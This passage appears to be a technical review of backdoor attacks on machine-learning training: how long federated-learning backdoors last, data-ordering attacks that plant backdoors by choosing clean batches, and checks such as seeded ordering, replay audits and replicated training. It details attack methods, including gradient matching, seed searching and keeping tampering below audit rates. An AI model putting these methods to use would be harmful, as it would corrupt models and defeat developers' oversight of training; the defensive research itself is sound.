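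Backdoors had a shorter lifespan when the attacker took part in every second round instead of every round. For the skin-colour triggers, it fell from 17 to 11 rounds with the ordinary attack and from 70 to 51 with Neurotoxin. The attacker seems to have made 40 attacks in both cases, spread over 80 rounds instead of 40 when they were spaced out. In the Pythia experiments, gaps between poisoned batches hardly affected how many poisoned sequences the model needed, but those experiments measured how backdoors are implanted rather than how long they last.

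### Overwriting and the weights that honest updates leave alone

Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain the fading by considering a single weight that the attacker has changed. If the honest participants' task also uses that weight, any of their updates may change it back, and the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round. Most of the size of a typical update comes from a small share of the weights. The Neurotoxin attack therefore avoids changing the weights that changed most in the previous round's joint update.

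Leaving out a few percent of the weights worked best. For the nationality triggers after 80 attack rounds, the backdoor's lifespan was 44 rounds with no weights left out, 197 with 5% left out and 6 with 45% left out. An attacker who leaves out too many weights can't teach the backdoor well.

Other results also fit the overwriting explanation. When Zhang, Panda and colleagues shortened a trigger from three common words to one, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds instead of 78. On images, an ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds in a classifier with 10 classes. It lasted 943 rounds in one with 100 classes, where each honest device has less data about the affected class, even though the attack was shorter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a word predictor in which word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word) make up 94% of the weights, and a participant updates only the embeddings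 of words in its own data. They think this is why backdoors with rare trigger sentences didn't show the early drop seen in images.

A backdoor can also last because it tolerates changes to the model's weights. In the 10-class image experiment, Neurotoxin reduced the largest curvature of the backdoor's loss from 899 to 210, so the same change in weights raised that loss less.

An attack's design makes a large difference to how long its backdoor lasts, even when the round of attack is fixed. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) compared two one-round attacks that injected their backdoors in the same round. On a traffic-sign dataset, one still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.8% after 120 rounds, while the other had an ASR of 1.0%.

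Attackers can also make a backdoor last without avoiding busy weights. The attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* anticipates other participants' updates and works even when the attacker gets few turns. But it targets servers that only clip updates, and combining updates in other ways, such as taking a median, can mitigate it. *SPA* (2025) makes the model's internal representation of triggered inputs resemble that of the target class, so that honest training does less to remove the backdoor. After attacks between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, the ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds on a server without defences.

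*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the attackers after the first 400 rounds. Neurotoxin's backdoor then declined gradually, while one with a trigger optimised to keep the backdoor separate from the main task stayed strong. An attack that stops early can leave a lasting backdoor. These papers change the advice to attackers more than they change the overwriting explanation, because their backdoors may last by leaving honest updates less to overwrite. Each paper compares its own method with older ones, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

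The choice of accuracy threshold can also change which backdoor seems most durable. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous attacks with sparse ones. With plain averaging, continuous attacks reached a higher peak accuracy (77.1% against 56.7%), but the paper describes sparse attacks as especially stealthy and durable. It also found that persistence depends on the threshold, which a single lifespan figure can hide, particularly if decay curves cross as they did in Pythia.

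### Why pretraining may behave differently

No study described here tests these findings in centralised pretraining, where an attacker has much less power over each update. In the image task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the federated attacker trained for about 60 steps on batches that were nearly a third poison, then multiplied the resulting weight change by 100. A poisoned web document supplies one of about a thousand gradients in a single batch, and the person who posted it can't scale that gradient or choose which weights it changes. Using a rare trigger is the closest they can come to Neurotoxin.

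Clean data is also used differently than in pretraining. An honest participant trains on its own small dataset and may return with the same data many rounds later. In the same image task, ten participants each train for two epochs on about 500 images, which makes about 10,000 image views per round. After 100 rounds, that equals 20 passes over the whole dataset, compared with about one in pretraining. The number of rounds a backdoor lasts in federated training therefore can't be converted into pretraining steps.

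The explanation for why late backdoors last also assumes that participants have different data, so their updates cancel. Pretraining batches are large random samples of one shuffled corpus, so their gradients should be more alike. Late poison might still last longer in pretraining, but the reason would be the lower learning rate.

The optimizer could also weaken Neurotoxin's protection. Because Adam rescales its updates separately for each weight, a weight with consistently small gradients can still move about as far as the others. A backdoor in such weights would be safer under plain gradient descent. A backdoor that depends on the embeddings of very rare words should be safer under both optimizers.

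Most of the federated models were tiny. Zhang, Panda and colleagues also attacked a 120-million-parameter GPT-2, and its backdoor accuracy stayed much higher after the attack than their smaller model's did. Larger models may well keep backdoors longer, but the attack began at round 0 for GPT-2 and round 2,000 for the smaller model, so timing could explain some or all of the difference.

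## Backdoors made by choosing the order of clean data

The federated attackers in the previous section who planted backdoors trained on poisoned examples, but an attacker inside the data pipeline may not need any. In the paper that started this line of research, Shumailov and colleagues badly damaged image classifiers by reordering ordinary training images. They also planted a backdoor by choosing which ordinary images a classifier trained on and when. This second attack selected examples as well as ordering them, and it worked well for only one of the two triggers they tried, so the common summary that reordering clean data can backdoor a model overstates the result.

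### Ranking the data with a second model

The attacker in the study sits between the stored dataset and the training program. During the first epoch, it passes the data along unchanged, keeps a copy of every example, and trains its own small model, called a surrogate, on the same batches. From the second epoch on, it ranks the stored examples by the surrogate's loss and serves them in an order that depends on the ranking. The training program still requests batches as usual, but the attacker discards the real ones after reading them. The surrogate keeps training alongside the real model, so its losses stay roughly up to date.

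Ranking examples by loss avoids computing the order-dependent term in the expansion for a run of $N$ batches. That term contains gradients and second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to find for every example. The loss is easier to compute and can serve as a substitute because examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients, while examples it gets right have almost none.

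Shumailov and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker never sees the real model. In the white-box version, the attacker can compute the real model's losses directly. Both versions cut accuracy sharply in a comparison on image classifiers. The surrogate can be much weaker than the real model. In the main image experiment, the surrogate was LeNet-5, a design from 1998, and the real model was ResNet-18.

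A commenter under *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, responds to the objection that anyone who can change the order of the data could probably change the data too. The commenter's example is a small code change that fixes the seed of the random-number generator. It looks like a harmless attempt to make training reproducible, but an attacker could have picked the seed for the order it produces. This attack would be weaker than the one in the paper, because a seed can only select one of the ordinary shuffles and can't respond to the model's losses during training.

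### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker can do to the batches. The table shows each one for an epoch of six examples, A to F, in batches of two.

| Method | What the attacker changes | A possible epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | AB, CD, EF |
| Batch reordering | The order of whole batches | EF, AB, CD |
| Batch reshuffling | Which examples share a batch | AE, CF, BD |
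| Batch replacement | Which examples appear, and how often | AE, AE, CF |

Under reordering and reshuffling, the model still trains on every example exactly once per epoch. Under replacement, some examples can repeat and others can be missing, like B and D in the last row. All three count as data-ordering attacks here because none alters an example.

For reordering and reshuffling, they tried four orders. The next table applies them to six examples with losses from 1 to 6.

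| Order | Sequence of losses |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| High to low | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
| Oscillating outward | 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1 |

In a reshuffling attack, the attacker sorts individual examples by difficulty and then divides them into batches. If six examples are ranked 1 to 6 from easiest to hardest, sorting them in that order gives the batches (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), so each batch contains examples of similar difficulty. In a reordering attack, the attacker sorts whole batches without changing their contents. Curriculum learning also orders data by difficulty, but to help the model learn.

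### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. ResNet-18 reached 90.5% test accuracy after normal training. The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy under each attack in 100-epoch training runs.

| Order | Reordering whole batches | Reshuffling single images |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 79.1% | 30.1% |
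| High to low | 79.7% | 31.0% |
| Oscillating inward | 78.2% | 28.9% |
| Oscillating outward | 78.7% | 26.1% |

Reordering caused a drop of 11 to 12 percentage points, and reshuffling caused a drop of 59 to 64. The four orders worked about equally well, which suggests that the exact sequence matters less than whether the batches are still random samples.

The reshuffling column understates the damage because it lists only each model's best result. Every reshuffled model did best in the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In almost all later epochs, the reshuffled image classifiers did about as well as random guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10.

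The reordering column may overstate the effect of order. Training on photographs normally crops and rotates each image at random in every epoch, so the model rarely sees the same picture twice. The attacker stored the pictures from the first epoch and reused them in every later one. When the researchers resampled the data in each epoch, reordering did far less harm, and some reordered models even beat normal training. Models can memorise fixed pictures more easily than varied ones, which fits the training accuracies of above 99% in the reordered runs and 95.5% in the normal one. Some of the 11 to 12 points therefore probably comes from losing the random crops and rotations. Replaying the stored pictures in random order would show how much.

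Results were mixed on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reordering lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points and reshuffling by 44 to 58. On AG News, a set of news articles labeled by topic, reordering left a small text classifier within a point of its normal accuracy. Reshuffling lowered its accuracy by 25 to 34 points with three of the orders and by less than 2 with the inward oscillation. Image classifiers like ResNet-18 rescale their internal activations using the statistics of the current batch, so batches of unusually similar images could lower their accuracy for that reason alone. The description of the text classifier mentions no such step, yet three of the four orders still greatly reduced its accuracy.

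A simplified calculation in the paper shows why moving single examples does more harm than moving whole batches. It treats the gradients as random numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that the second derivative always lies between two positive numbers $m$ and $M$. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, serving the largest ones first is guaranteed to raise the expected size of the order-dependent term when

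$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right)$$

The attacker needs gradients that vary a lot compared with their average. Averaging 32 examples into a batch leaves the mean gradient $\mu$ unchanged but divides the standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. An attacker who can only reorder whole batches therefore has much less variation to exploit than one who can reorder individual examples.

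Standard proofs that stochastic gradient descent converges assume that each batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. Shumailov and colleagues show that without this assumption, the bound in one such proof gains an extra term. The term grows when the gradients of the served batches oppose the true gradient, and neither a smaller learning rate nor longer training obviously removes it.

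The effect also appeared in a model with only two parameters, which fits a straight line to noisy points. Serving the points one at a time, sorted by error, kept the parameters oscillating around the best line without settling on it. With four points per batch, the oscillations shrank and the model converged. So the weakness doesn't require a large network, although small batches make it worse.

Across many settings, the attacks worked as long as the surrogate could learn, didn't converge immediately, and had a high enough learning rate. The ResNet-18 runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its usual default, which favours an attack that reorders data. Large language models train with much lower learning rates and much larger batches.

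### One rearranged epoch

In another test, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch of a 100-epoch run and kept the data in random order for the rest. The most harmful attack filled each batch with images from a single class. It undid much of what ResNet-18 had learned, and the effect was still visible 90 epochs later. A milder attack, which sorted batches from low to high loss, left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

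This is better evidence that order has lasting effects than the 100-epoch attacks are, because the model trained on randomly ordered data in 99 of the 100 epochs. It is also an example of path dependence. The 3% gap is small enough that confirming it would take several runs with different seeds. The error bars in the published plot show how much accuracy varied between batches, which is a poor guide to how much it would vary between runs.

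### Choosing clean examples that imitate poisoned ones

The damage attacks make a model worse overall, but a backdoor has to change it in one particular way, so the attacker needs to control the direction of the updates as well as their order.

The method relies on the fact that a batch affects the model only through its gradient. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, gives them the target label and computes the gradient that this poisoned batch would produce. It never serves that batch. Instead, it looks for a batch of unaltered, correctly labelled images with a similar gradient and serves that one. If $P$ is the poisoned batch, $C$ a candidate clean batch and $\theta_k$ the current weights, the attacker tries to make this as small as possible:

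$$\left\|\nabla \hat{L}(P, \theta_k) - \nabla \hat{L}(C, \theta_k)\right\|^2$$

A linear model shows how this can work. The model has two weights and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label $y$. The gradient for one example is then the prediction error times the input:

$$\nabla L = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,(x_1, x_2)$$

At zero weights, the model predicts 0 for every input, so the gradient is $-y\,(x_1, x_2)$. A poisoned example with input (1, 1) and label 1 has the gradient (−1, −1). Two clean examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 1, have the gradients (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to (−1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1 and summed gradients, either the poisoned example or the clean pair moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). Averaging the clean gradients would halve the pair's step. Someone inspecting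 the clean pair would find two real examples with the right labels.

The gradients match exactly only at these weights. At (0.1, 0.1), the model predicts 0.2 for the poisoned input and 0.1 for each clean one, so the poisoned gradient is (−0.8, −0.8) and the clean pair's is (−0.9, −0.9). These still point in the same direction and differ only in size. In a neural network, the directions would also drift apart, so the attacker has to search again for each batch.

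### Triggers that clean data cannot teach

Suppose the linear model gets a third feature, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The poisoned example is then (1, 1, 1), and its gradient at zero weights is (−1, −1, −1). Each gradient is a multiple of its input, and every clean example has 0 in the third place, so every clean gradient does too, whatever the weights and labels are. So no selection of clean examples can move the third weight from zero. Clean examples can still raise the first two weights, but the model then treats (1, 1, 0) exactly like (1, 1, 1), so it has no backdoor.

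Shumailov and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, which means roughly that clean gradients vary in every possible direction. The assumption fails if a feature never occurs in the clean data. It also fails for any network with more weights than training examples, because 50,000 gradients can't span a space with millions of dimensions. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack works on the kind of network they backdoored. Experiments have to show whether it is enough for clean gradients to roughly match the backdoor gradient.

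Photographs are fairly easy for the attacker because every pixel varies across the training images, and a trigger such as a white band at the top of a picture looks a little like a bright sky. Text is harder because if a token never appears in the clean text, its input embedding gets no gradient from that text. Most nonsense phrases split into tokens that do appear elsewhere, so this doesn't rule out the attack, but the attacker would have to teach the model about a combination of tokens that the clean text hardly ever contains.

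Clean data does little to erase a backdoor with a rare trigger. A data-ordering attack, however, has to build its trigger from features that are common in clean data. Later clean data will contain those features with other labels, which should erase the backdoor faster.

### The backdoor test

For the main backdoor test, Shumailov and colleagues trained VGG16, another image classifier, normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then fed it ten chosen batches. They used two triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole image and nine white lines that blanked out the top. Each affected about 30% of the image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three batch sizes, with standard deviations across target classes.

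| Training | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clean data | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0% | 77.1 ± 17.0% | 69.5 ± 20.7% |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6% | 48.8 ± 23.3% | 68.1 ± 18.6% |
| White lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4% | 25.0 ± 3.8% | 21.8 ± 4.5% |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7% | 16.6 ± 4.8% | 16.2 ± 4.0% |
| Real poisoned images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

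The 10% in the top row is chance level for ten classes. The attack hardly affected clean accuracy, which was 78% to 83% in the attacked models and 80% to 82% after normal training.

With the flag trigger and access to the model, the attack worked almost as well as training on poisoned examples. With the white-lines trigger, it mostly failed, and the black-box version scored only 6 to 7 points above chance. Both triggers change the image by a similar amount, so the pattern itself must matter. The flag may resemble features that clean images of some classes already have, but the paper doesn't test this.

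The paper's summary gives 91% for the white-box attack and 68% for the black-box attack, but these are the best results of each kind and come from different batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, where the white-box attack scored 91%, the black-box attack scored 56%. The black-box results show no clear trend with batch size, and with standard deviations of around 20 points, the differences between them could easily be noise.

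The large standard deviations also mean that the attack's success depends heavily on the target class. An ASR can't exceed 100%, so an average of 91% with a standard deviation of 13 points implies that the attack did much worse on a few classes than on the rest. An attacker who needed a particular target class couldn't rely on the average.

The trigger causes some errors that the attacker didn't choose. In the black-box attack at a batch size of 64, the classifier gave the wrong label to 78% of images with the flag but gave the target label to only 49%, so at least 29% got a wrong label other than the target. A trigger this large also disturbs a normal classifier. Without any attack, the error rate was about 18% to 20% on clean images and 27% to 31% on triggered ones. Shumailov and colleagues describe the method as controlling what the model decides when it makes a mistake on inputs far from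 its training data. That is narrower than making the model misread something it would otherwise recognise, such as a stop sign with a small sticker.

It's also unclear how many chosen batches the attack needed. The caption of the results table gives ten, after ten normal epochs. The main text describes up to 20 for every 50,000 normal images over ten epochs, then another 80, or up to 280 in total. Most models had settled after three to five chosen batches, according to the main text, so the larger number may not have been necessary.

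A related experiment used the same method to change the label a network gave to one randomly chosen image, with no trigger. The label changed after three to five chosen batches for ResNet-18 and a smaller relative of VGG16, about ten for a compact network called MobileNet, and about 50 for VGG16. Oddly, VGG16 apparently learned a whole backdoor more quickly than it changed its label for one image, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

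All of these figures describe implantation, not persistence, because they come from models that had just trained on the chosen batches.

### Whether reordering alone is enough

In the backdoor experiments, the attacker chose which images to use and could repeat some and skip others. The peer-reviewed version's section title, "Backdoors with batch replacement", therefore describes the attack more accurately than the results table's heading, "Only reordered natural data", or the conclusion's phrase "careful reordering". The experiments with pure reordering, in which the model trains on every example once per epoch, showed only a loss of accuracy.

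In the one-weight model from earlier, selecting which examples to train on can move the weight much further than reordering them. Suppose the weight measures how strongly a white stripe counts as evidence for class $+1$, and the clean data contains equally many striped images labelled $+1$ and $-1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on one image of each kind leaves the weight at $-0.01$ or $+0.01$, depending on the order. If an attacker replaces the $-1$ image with a repeat of the $+1$ image, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to 0.19. In the expansion, order affects only the smaller $\eta^2$ term, while selection also changes the larger $\eta$ term.

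Reordering alone can achieve more when there are more images to reorder. With ten striped images of each kind, an attacker who serves all the $-1$ images first and all the $+1$ images last ends the epoch with a weight of about 0.42. The $+1$ images have to come last because the $-1$ images must appear somewhere in the epoch and would otherwise undo the effect. So a backdoor made by reordering alone seems possible in principle, provided the attacker controls the end of the run.

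The actual experiment may have been close to this. Ten batches of 32 contain 320 of the 50,000 images. If none repeated, serving them at the start of the eleventh epoch and stopping there would be the same as reshuffling that epoch, but the method didn't forbid repeats. A cleaner test would train the model on each image exactly once per epoch, put the matching images in the last few batches, and compare the ASR with that of the replacement attack. Running another clean epoch afterwards would also show how long each backdoor lasts.

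Later work has sometimes repeated the stronger claim. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, mention in a footnote that an attacker can plant a backdoor by only reordering the training data. Their paper proposes a defence based on repeating parts of a training run on several servers, and tests it against a range of backdoor attacks on images and text. The listed attacks don't include a data-ordering attack, so the footnote adds no new evidence. (Nicolas Papernot is also an author of both papers.)

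### The cost and limits of matching gradients

Finding the clean batch that best matches a poisoned one is intractable for realistic datasets, because the number of possible batches is astronomically large. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random candidates instead and kept the best. If a random batch has a probability $q$ of being close enough, and the attacker accepts a probability $p$ of finding none, the number of candidates it needs is

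$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $p = 5\%$, $n$ is about 298, so 300 candidates are enough to find one of the best 1% of batches about 95% of the time. If only one batch in a million were close enough, the attacker would need about three million candidates.

Even a batch among the best 1% may match the poisoned gradient poorly. For the flag trigger at a batch size of 32, the gap between the clean and poisoned gradients shrank over the first hundred or so candidates, then levelled off at very roughly three-quarters of its original size. The backdoor still worked, so the clean batches don't seem to need to copy the poisoned gradient closely. They probably only need to push the weights in a useful direction more often than not. The researchers also filled up to 30% of each chosen batch with ordinary images, which made the match worse but kept the model learning its normal task.

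Larger batches should make the search harder. Suppose the gradients of single clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the poisoned batch's gradient is 1 away from the clean average in that direction. The average of 32 random clean examples has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the poisoned gradient is 5.7 standard deviations away. At a batch size of 128 it is 11.3 standard deviations away, and at Pythia's 1,024 it is 32. This may be why the white-box flag attack fell from 91% to 69% as the batches grew. The paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated search than random sampling could find better matches.

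Research on data forging tests more strictly how well clean batches can imitate each other. A forger trains a model on one dataset and then claims to have used another, offering as proof batches from the second dataset that give nearly the same updates. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that the probability that one dataset can forge another from the same source approaches 1 as batches grow. This result doesn't help someone plant a backdoor, because large clean batches resemble each other when their gradients approach the same average, and the gradient of a poisoned batch approaches a different one.

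Later papers cast more doubt on forging. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods can't produce gradients similar enough to escape detection. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches capable of forging an update are extremely rare in realistic data, and that a forger would have to use very unusual examples. A backdoor needs much less precision than a forgery, so neither result rules out the ordering attack, but they make it unlikely that clean data could exactly reproduce the effect of a poisoned run.

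The search also takes computing power, because a white-box attacker has to compute a gradient for every candidate, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Ten chosen batches with 300 candidates each add about 3,000 steps, or nearly two epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 32. In a run like Pythia's, the same search would add about 2% to the total computation. An insider at a large laboratory could perhaps get that much computing power, but would have to search while the run was under way, because the match depends on the current weights. Training would have to pause during the search, or the attacker would need a second cluster with an up-to-date copy of the model. A black-box attacker can search on a small surrogate with much less computation, but the ASR was lower in most of the tests.

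### Single-pass training and language models

The published attack doesn't transfer directly to language-model pretraining, because it uses the first epoch to collect the data and a single-pass run has no second epoch in which to use it. An insider with access to the stored corpus could read ahead and skip the collection stage. Replacement would then mean showing some documents twice and leaving others out. The attacker would also have far more text to choose from, and Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective as datasets grow. However, larger batches and lower learning rates give the attacker less influence per step, and reordering barely affected the text classifier in their accuracy tests.

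"Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks" reports in an appendix that similar backdoor attacks work on language tasks, but the model tested was a small text classifier, which is very different from a model that writes text. The pretraining tests by Souly and colleagues varied the density, frequency and position of poisoned documents, and didn't try to build a backdoor from clean text alone. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published attempt to build one this way in language-model pretraining, and no independent replication of the original image result. Cost can't explain the lack of a replication, since the code is public and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is a small experiment by current standards.

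Language switching would be a convenient behaviour to test first. Some web documents change from English to German partway through, and a researcher could look for ones in which a particular common phrase appears shortly before the change. To separate the effect of order from that of selection, the researcher could train one model with these documents scattered at random, another with the same documents grouped near the end, and a third with extra copies of them. The phrase would also need to appear in many documents that stay in English, so that the test could show whether ordinary text weakens the association.

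## Checking that training followed the declared data order

Inspecting every training example won't reveal an attack that changes only their order, so developers have to check the order itself. One way is to derive the order from a random seed that no attacker can choose, record each batch, and rerun some of the training steps to confirm that the record is accurate. These checks reliably catch tampering that spans hundreds of steps, but they can easily miss an attack that needs only ten. They also don't protect against poisoned examples already in the dataset, which require other defences.

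### Why an unchanged dataset proves little

A data-ordering attack leaves the examples unchanged, so a developer can't detect it by checking each example against a hash stored before training. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. Counting how often the model trained on each example would expose an attacker who repeats some examples and skips others, but not one who only rearranges them. Testing whether the order looks random can also miss an attack, since a few chosen batches in an otherwise random run look much like any others.

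Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. They compare training to cryptography, where a compromised random-number generator can undermine an otherwise sound system.

### Fixing the order with a seed

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a seed that depends on the dataset itself. If the dataset contains examples $d_1, \dots, d_a$, and $H$ is a public hash function, the seed is

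$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

where $\circ$ joins strings together and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public generator turns $s$ into the model's starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. Anyone who has the hashes of the examples can recompute the seed and the order.

Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so an attacker has to finish writing the poisoned examples before learning when the model will train on them. This makes it hard to write examples for a particular moment in training.

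The trainer's free choice of $r$ leaves a gap, because it allows about 4.3 billion seeds. Checking where a few documents land under a given seed takes very little computation, so an attacker could try every seed. The table shows how likely this search is to find a seed that puts every poisoned example in the last tenth of a single-pass run.

| Poisoned examples | Chance with one seed | Chance that at least one of 4.3 billion seeds works |
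|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | almost certain |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |
| 12 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.4% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the best seed would put about 60 in the last tenth of training, compared with 25 on average. Trying seeds therefore gives useful control over where a handful of examples appear, but only modest control over a few hundred. Finding a seed that plants a backdoor through the order of clean data would be much harder, because testing each seed would require training at least a small surrogate model on that order.

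The 32-bit limit doesn't stop a determined attacker, who can add a space to one document and get another 4.3 billion seeds to try. It is better to publish the dataset's hash first and then take the random number from a source nobody controls. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes a commitment to the dataset and a public seed that determines the sampler's choices. The seed could come from a public beacon, which releases unpredictable random numbers at fixed times, as long as the developer commits to using the first number released after the hash is published.

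A seed determines what the data loader should serve, but a compromised loader can ignore it. If the attacker controls only the loader, the developer can hash each batch as it reaches the training program and compare it with the hash of the batch that separate code derives from the seed. The hash has to cover the tokens or pixels, because a malicious loader could report the right file names while serving different data. For images, the random crops and rotations also have to come from the seed, or the hashes won't match. If the attacker controls the training program as well, the hashes could be false, and someone has to test them against the model.

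### Looking for traces of the order in the model

Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to the text they have just trained on, which leaves a trace of the data order in the saved checkpoints. Their test takes a sample of examples that the model supposedly trained on between two checkpoints and measures how much the loss on each one improved, compared with the loss on held-out text. More than half of the sample should improve by more than the median training example if the claimed order is true, and about half should if it is false. Testing 1% of the examples added about 1.3% to the computation used for the training run.

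The test can place an example only within a stretch between checkpoints. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, each stretch lasted 1,000 steps and contained about 490 million tokens, so an attacker could reorder all the text within a stretch without failing the test. The trace also seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and an attacker might most want to act. The test also can't detect extra examples that the verifier doesn't know to look for. Choi and colleagues can catch large additions by retraining the suspicious stretches, but they state that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

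### Replaying part of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a more direct check. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batch indices and signatures of the data. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The original aim was to let owners prove they had trained a model, so that a thief couldn't claim it without doing as much computation.

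Attackers soon found ways to forge such records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes forgeries that take much less computation than an honest record. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that those attacks depended on lenient settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints. They then built forgeries that took less computation than the earlier ones and worked across different settings.

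Graphics processors introduce small differences between identical runs, so the verifier has to tolerate some error, and a forger can keep false results within that tolerance. The verifier also checks only the largest updates to save time, which lets an attacker decide which steps get checked. Someone tampering with the data order could avoid detection by keeping the altered steps smaller than the largest honest ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning optimises, and they suggest commitments as a promising direction.

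Two systems use commitments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires the trainer to seal a record of every step before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to replay, so the trainer can't rewrite the record to suit the audit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps a signed record that includes a hash of each batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. With 1% of updates replayed, the system detected undeclared data with near certainty in the amounts known to make poisoning work. It slowed training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

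That detection result applies to tampering spread evenly over the run. If a verifier replays each step with probability $p$ and the attacker falsified $k$ steps, the chance of catching at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Falsified steps | 1% of steps replayed | 10% of steps replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% |

The clean-data backdoor in image classifiers needed about ten chosen batches, so an audit of 1% of the steps would miss it about nine times out of ten. Concentrating an attack in a few steps makes it harder to catch, whatever the effect on implanting the backdoor. Batch hashes help because a verifier can compare all of them with the declared order without replaying any steps. To pass this comparison, an attacker who altered batches would have to record false hashes, which a replay could expose.

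Xia and colleagues also tried favouring steps with unusual losses or update sizes when choosing which to check. Compared with uniform sampling, this cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. But it took 38% longer when the trainer had skipped updates, because those steps didn't look unusual. Well-chosen clean batches might not look unusual either. Their list of threats includes backdoors and manipulated randomness, but they didn't test a data-ordering attack.

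The tolerance problem has also eased. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact reproduction is harder when the verifier uses different hardware, so *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for differences caused by hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses trusted hardware to recompute a random subset of steps against a public specification that covers how batches are selected. It also keeps a separate tally of the small deviations that the tolerance allows, so they can't add up unnoticed.

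Liu and Sharma instead trust a program on the trainer's own machine to sign their records, and assume that the trainer can't tamper with its disguised code. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this assumption, because they let a trainer prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes for training. Liu and Sharma consider such methods too slow, and cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

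### Repeating training on several servers

A client without much computing power can pay other companies to repeat parts of the training. Jia and colleagues divide a training job into stretches of, for example, 2,000 steps. One main server trains the whole model. For a few stretches chosen at random, the client sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other servers and compares the models they return.

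The client compares the models' behaviour rather than their weights, because an attacker can keep the weights close to normal by training on the poison with a low learning rate. It measures the distance between each pair of models and looks for the tightest cluster of distances, which should contain those between honest servers' models. If the main server's distances to the others don't fit this cluster, the client treats that server as malicious. This works if enough servers are honest and the dishonest ones don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. Reliable detection required about six honest servers.

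With 16 servers, half of them malicious, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly over 15 runs. Its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious. But a client that replicates only some stretches may miss the one the attacker altered. If the attacker alters one stretch out of 45, replicating nine gives a 20% chance of including it. Replicating nine stretches on each of 15 extra servers takes as much compute as three more complete training runs.

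The benign cluster was more spread out early in training, when updates vary more. Jia and colleagues aren't very worried about this because their image classifier forgot backdoors that an attacker inserted only at the start. The main server also doesn't know how long training will last, so it can't easily save its attack for the end, although a falling learning rate might reveal that the end is near.

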